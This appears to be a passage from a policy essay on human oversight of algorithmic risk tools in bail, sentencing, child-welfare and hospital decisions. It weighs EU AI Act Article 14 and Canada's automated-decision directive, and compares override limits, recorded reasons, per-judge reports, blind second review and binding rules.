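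Chance alone could lead two people to use the same tool differently. The paper cites studies in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people more skeptical of it later. If one judge sees the tool make a serious mistake in her first month and a colleague sees none for three years, they may rely on it very differently even though it is equally accurate for both. The paper's framework assumes that a person's decisions don't depend on whether colleagues have the tool. This is doubtful in an office where people discuss cases, because a story about one bad recommendation could make everyone more skeptical.

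Some changes happen only as new people arrive. Yang found that federal judges appointed after *Booker* seemed to follow the guidelines less closely than judges who had served when the guidelines were binding. In Allegheny County, by contrast, screeners hired after the tool arrived followed its scores more closely than senior colleagues who had first worked without it. Both groups of veterans may have kept habits from the system they started in. If so, the full effect of making advice binding or advisory may not appear until most of the staff have been replaced. In a court with life appointments, that could take decades.

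## What should human oversight of algorithms require?

Lawmakers who worry that an algorithm will make mistakes often require a person to oversee it. They assume that someone with the power to override the algorithm will notice its mistakes and correct them. They also assume, usually without saying so, that any competent overseer would catch roughly the same ones. But if overseers differ as much as bail judges do, two defendants under the same law may get very different protection from the algorithm's mistakes.

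### Oversight in European and Canadian law

The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in courts, law enforcement and medical devices. The Act's *Article 14*, which the European Commission has published online as amended in July 2026, requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. The supplier must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stop it safely. Overseers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output in any particular situation.

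Article 14 also addresses automation bias, the tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output." Suppliers must enable overseers to remain aware of it, especially when a system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. But awareness may not be enough, since even physicians trained to use AI followed incorrect advice from language models.

Article 14 mostly requires that overseers be given the means to do the job. A court could give every judge an override button and a warning about automation bias, and two judges could still use the button in opposite ways. The word "effectively" might rule out oversight that never catches anything, but Article 14 does not explain how to measure effectiveness or mention differences between overseers.

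It comes closest in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The second person adds less protection if both tend to make the same mistakes, as with two radiologists who use the same AI.

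Article 14 does not apply yet. The Act's general starting date was August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as certain uses in courts and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

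Systems already in use by then will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A court that introduces a risk tool in early 2027 and leaves it unchanged could therefore use it for more than three years before Article 14 applies.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the law, so the standards could strongly influence what counts as effective oversight. They could still call for evidence of how well overseers perform.

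The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that federal institutions use to make or support administrative decisions about people and businesses. The *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes systems that only assist an official who makes the final decision. Unlike Article 14, the directive lists consistent decisions among its aims.

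The directive sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. In the version in force in April 2024, systems at the two lower levels could make decisions without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, where the effects of a decision are often hard or impossible to reverse, people had to be able to intervene during the process, and a human had to make the final decision.

A department finds its system's level with the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and a score above 50 percent puts a system in the upper two levels. Strong answers about safeguards reduce the risk score by 15 percent. A system that scores 95 points, or 56 percent, would drop to about 81 points, or 48 percent, and no longer need a human to make the final decision.

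Canada's directive sensibly does not assume that a human decision is always the best safeguard. But where it requires one, it has much the same gap as Article 14. Departments must train staff and monitor the system's outcomes, but the directive does not expressly require them to check whether some officials make better overrides than others.

### Can people do what these rules ask?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that most people cannot do what the policies expect of them. It argues that the policies are therefore harmful, because the promise of oversight makes faulty tools seem acceptable. When a tool does harm, its maker and the agency using it can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

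Suppose a tool gives the wrong advice about one family in five. A county would not use the tool without human review, but adopts it because screeners can correct its errors. If the screeners correct only a quarter of those errors and add none of their own, 15 percent of families will still get the wrong decision.

Green would shift the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process.

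Much of the evidence from courts and hospitals supports Green's doubts about people's ability to oversee algorithms. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city chose whom to release less accurately than the algorithm, and many doctors in Singapore dismissed alerts too quickly to have read them. But a minority of those judges did better than the algorithm, and Allegheny County's screeners often noticed when a software fault had made a family's score too low. If no one had been able to override the algorithms, these judges and screeners could not have made their corrections.

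The software fault also shows a limit to what an agency can prove in advance. Allegheny County did not know that its tool would miscalculate scores, so a trial of the tool working properly would have understated the value of screeners who could look up the facts. A hearing before a person also has some value apart from accuracy, because it lets a defendant explain a missed court date, which a points-based score does not.

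This reply justifies keeping some human overseers, but not the current rules. If about one judge in ten improves on the algorithm, a law that gives all judges the same freedom to override it mainly helps the defendants who are assigned one of those judges. The screeners' corrections helped individual families but did not fix the tool. Green's proposal and the case for human judgment both depend on whether an agency can find out which overrides help and act on that knowledge.

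### A plan for judges

Brandon Garrett and John Monahan set out a more detailed plan for judges in *Judging Risk*. They found that in Virginia in 2016, the share of nonviolent offenders rated low-risk by the state's tool who received an alternative to the usual jail or prison sentence ranged from 7 to 85 percent, depending on the judge. In their survey, strong majorities of the state's judges agreed that sentencing should take the risk of reoffending into account but reported a lack of alternatives to prison.

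Garrett and Monahan want public bodies to decide openly which outcomes a tool should predict and where its cutoffs should be, and to publish the tool so that independent researchers can test it. They want judges to receive the results in a form they can understand, since people may respond differently to "20 out of 100 offenders" than to "high risk." They also want judges to have more training and time.

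They also suggest making some advice presumptive. For example, the tool might recommend no jail or prison for the lowest-risk offenders, and a judge who disagreed would have to state a convincing reason on the record. A state sentencing commission could then review those reasons. To save time, software could offer a menu of common reasons, such as the lack of a suitable program in the area. Judges would receive feedback on how they use the tool, with allowance for what is available locally.

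Another proposal is to separate the decision about incarceration from the decision about treatment. In an early version of Virginia's tool, an unemployed, unmarried man under 20 started with nine points, and any further points ruled out recommending him for an alternative sentence. Judges and probation officers knew that such men often reoffend, but thought these men needed services most. If a judge recorded the two decisions separately, a reviewer could see whether she disagreed with the tool about the man's risk or wanted him to get treatment despite that risk.

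Garrett and Monahan want judges to know that ignoring risk assessments will bring closer review, as departing from sentencing guidelines does. The federal experience suggests that such review can make judges more consistent. But the plan mainly scrutinizes departures from the advice, so judges would have to defend rejecting bad advice, even for good reasons, but could accept it without attracting attention. The plan also leaves open how much difference between judges would count as a problem, because Garrett and Monahan take no position on how consistent judges should be.

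### Two officers with the same override rate

In Virginia, pretrial officers calculate a defendant's risk score and send a recommendation to the judge. They can override the tool's recommendation, but under state guidelines, they should not do so more than 15 percent of the time, according to *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024). The study draws on interviews with 74 people who work in or around pretrial programs across the United States, 48 of them in Virginia.

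Compliance with the limit is easy to check but doesn't show whether the overrides are right. Suppose two officers each review 100 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong, and an auditor knows which 20. Each officer overrides 15 recommendations.

| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overridden | 15 | 15 |
| Overrides that corrected an error | 12 | 3 |
| Overrides that created an error | 3 | 12 |
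| Errors the officer accepted | 8 | 17 |
| Wrong recommendations sent to the judge | 11 | 29 |

The first officer almost halves the number of errors, while the second raises it from 20 to 29. The second officer does no better than someone who picks 15 recommendations at random, since 15 percent of the 20 wrong ones is 3. When there are only two options, such as release and detention, the number of errors that remain is:

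errors left = tool's errors + overrides − 2 × correct overrides

An officer therefore improves on the tool only if more than half of her overrides are correct.

Suppose the state then lowers the limit to 10 percent, and each officer gives up a third of both good and bad overrides. The first officer's errors rise from 11 to 14, and the second's fall from 29 to 26. The total stays at 40, the same as if neither officer had overridden anything. An auditor who pooled their cases would conclude that overrides make no difference, even though on balance the first officer's overrides prevent errors and the second's add them.

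A limit on overrides also encourages people to hide them. Virginia's officers can describe aggravating or mitigating circumstances to the court without formally overriding the tool, and Riley notes that this lets them get around the 15 percent rule. One officer admitted that when a score was close to a cutoff, they would change the answers about the defendant's job or drug use to see whether the recommendation changed. Sometimes the officer kept the new answer, and the records would then show that the officer had agreed with the tool.

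### Recorded reasons

Requiring a reason for each override can help an agency see what its tool is missing. If several magistrates write that a defendant missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, the county knows to add custody records to the tool. In Allegheny County, a list of cases where screeners found facts that contradicted the score might have exposed the software fault sooner.

Reasons for an override are useful only if someone can check them. A reviewer can look up whether a man was in custody on a certain date, but can hardly check "flight risk," which was enough to justify an override in Kentucky. Garrett and Monahan's suggested menu of reasons has the same problem, because one of its options is that the judge believes the risk is higher than the tool indicates. A menu also makes it easy to pick whichever reason is quickest to select, as some of the Saudi doctors may have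 done with drug alerts.

People may also leave out the real reason. One officer told Riley that he or she recommends against release in rape cases, whatever the tool advises, so that the judge will be blamed for any later crime. An officer is unlikely to choose "fear of blame" from a menu, so the record would probably cite the seriousness of the charge, which is real but was not the deciding reason.

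A stated reason improves due process for the defendant because it gives the defense something to challenge. But giving reasons takes time, and in the Harris County bail case a federal appeals court thought it would be too burdensome to make judges explain every refusal in writing. If only overrides require an explanation, judges in a hurry also have a reason to follow the tool. A court could reduce that pressure by also asking for a short reason in a random sample of cases where the judge followed the advice.

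### Reports on each decision maker

A report on each person's overrides would show who departs from the tool, in which direction and in which kinds of case. It could also reveal a disagreement about policy that is hard to see in individual decisions. Garrett and Monahan describe a journalist's review of bail in Chicago in 2016. It found that judges set bail for 98 percent of people charged with possessing a gun, while the tool recommended bail in about 5 percent of those cases. Nearly every judge must have been overriding the same advice. The county could then decide whether the judges or the tool had the right policy on guns, which would be more useful than criticizing judges one at a time.

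Reports are less useful for judging individuals. Like a limit, they do not show whose overrides are right. They also have to account for chance, differences in the cases each person receives and the programs available locally.

Officers can game a report the same way they can game a limit, by changing the information they enter. Judges usually don't enter this information, but they can appear to comply, for example by accepting advice to release someone and then adding conditions the person can't meet. A court could detect this by also reporting how many people actually leave jail.

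Publishing the reports could threaten judges' independence. Elections already influence how judges respond to advice, and an opponent could easily use a list of a judge's lenient overrides in a campaign advertisement. Confidential reports would reduce this pressure but would also prevent defendants and researchers from seeing how judges differ. One compromise would be to publish the distribution across judges without names and give each judge her own figures.

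### Blind second review

A more direct test is to have other people decide a random sample of the same cases without seeing the original decisions. If they also don't see the algorithm's output, it can't lead them into the same errors. Of the five options, only this one directly shows whether another decision maker would have decided a case differently, because it partly fills in the grid in which every judge decides every case.

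The sample should include accepted recommendations as well as overrides. In the example of the two officers, the first accepted 8 errors in 85 recommendations and the second accepted 17 in 85. An audit limited to overrides would miss all of those errors, even though automation bias is the problem Article 14 describes.

Reviewers make mistakes too. A reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time, regardless of the case, would approve 68 percent of the first officer's overrides and 32 percent of the second's, instead of the true 80 and 20 percent. That difference is still obvious, but most real differences will be smaller. To reliably distinguish an officer whose overrides are approved 60 percent of the time from one whose overrides are approved 40 percent of the time, an auditor would need about 95 overrides from each. At a 15 percent override rate, each officer would have to handle more than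 600 recommendations.

If two reviewers independently judge each file, the agency can also see how often they disagree. When they disagree often, the agency should be slow to blame the original decision maker. Even if both reviewers think a decision was wrong, that doesn't prove it was, because a skilled judge may notice something that most colleagues overlook. When outcomes are known, as they are for people released against the tool's advice, the agency should compare them with the reviewers' opinions.

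Random, unannounced sampling is hard to game, but reviewers can judge only what the file contains. A judge who mentions only the facts that support her decision will usually look right. Recordings of hearings would help, and so would reviewers from another courthouse, who have less reason to protect a colleague. In training, an agency could also include old files with deliberately altered scores to learn whether its staff notice when the tool is wrong. It should not do this in live cases, because a false score could put someone in jail.

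A review of 200 files at 10 minutes each would take about 33 hours, or 67 if two people read each file, and a large court could spare that much staff time. If reviewers think that someone now in jail should be free, the court can't fairly just record their view and leave the person there, so the review needs a quick route to a new hearing. Judges may also resent having colleagues check their decisions. Using the results for feedback and to improve the tool, rather than for discipline, would threaten their independence less.

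### More freedom for those with a good record

If some people's overrides are better than others', an agency might let those people override freely and require everyone else to follow the tool more closely. The mid-Atlantic study offers some support for this, because differences in judges' skill largely persisted over time. But the study could not reliably rate most individual judges, and giving that freedom to the wrong people could do harm.

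Suppose 6 of 62 judges are better than the algorithm, and a test classifies each judge correctly 80 percent of the time. It would pass about 5 of these 6 judges and about 11 of the other 56, so more than two-thirds of the judges given extra freedom would be no better than the algorithm. A stricter test would pass fewer of those judges but also exclude more of the skilled ones.

Judges and doctors could also improve their records without making better decisions. If a court looked only at misconduct among released defendants, a judge could detain anyone who seemed at all risky. A doctor could pass difficult cases to a colleague. A fair record requires comparable cases and a way to count unnecessary detention as well as misconduct.

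This option would also deliberately create a difference between decision makers. Two defendants with the same record, both recommended for detention, could face judges with unequal power to disregard the advice. That is hard to reconcile with equal treatment, and a chief judge who decided which colleagues had earned more discretion would have considerable influence over them. The option may suit hospitals and hotlines better, since they already supervise staff and give experienced people more responsibility.

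Courts could use the same evidence less divisively. If they can identify skilled judges with some confidence, they could assign those judges more of the hardest cases or ask them to act as blind reviewers. Every judge would have the same powers, and skilled judges would help more defendants.

### Binding rules for clear cases

When most people would agree about a case, an agency can take it away from individual decision makers. Kentucky did this for certain low-risk defendants with Administrative Release, which removed nearly all the differences between judges for that group. Similarly, Canada's directive allows decisions without direct human involvement only where the likely impact is low or moderate.

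When no one can override a tool's recommendation, people have more reason to influence the information that goes into it. Albright found no sign that Kentucky's officers manipulated that information, but Riley's interviews show that honest officers can interpret the same question differently. One Virginia officer counted a defendant as employed with at least 20 hours of work a week, however informal. A colleague in the same office required at least 30 hours and did not count odd jobs. Under a binding rule, that difference could decide whether a defendant is released.

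Kentucky reduces this problem by calculating Public Safety Assessment scores in state-run call centers, without relying on an interview with the defendant. Staff are easier to train and check when they work in one place. But officers still prepare reports for the judge and can emphasize facts favoring release or detention, so centralizing the score limits only some of their discretion.

An automatic rule threatens due process much more when it detains people than when it releases them. Automatic release spares a defendant a hearing she probably doesn't need, and the main risk is to the public. Automatic detention would take away someone's freedom without anyone considering their circumstances. In the Harris County case, the appeals court objected to judges who set bail almost automatically for people who could not pay it. A binding rule to detain would be open to the same objection, even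 if it treated everyone alike.

Article 14 might also limit binding rules in Europe, because it provides that overseers should be able to disregard a high-risk system's output in any particular situation. This applies "as appropriate and proportionate," so courts may have to decide how far the article permits automatic release.

A binding rule also prevents overrides, which might correct or reveal a fault like the one in Allegheny County's tool. An agency that automates some decisions should therefore have people check a random sample of those cases against the original records, and be ready to suspend the rule if the scores are wrong.
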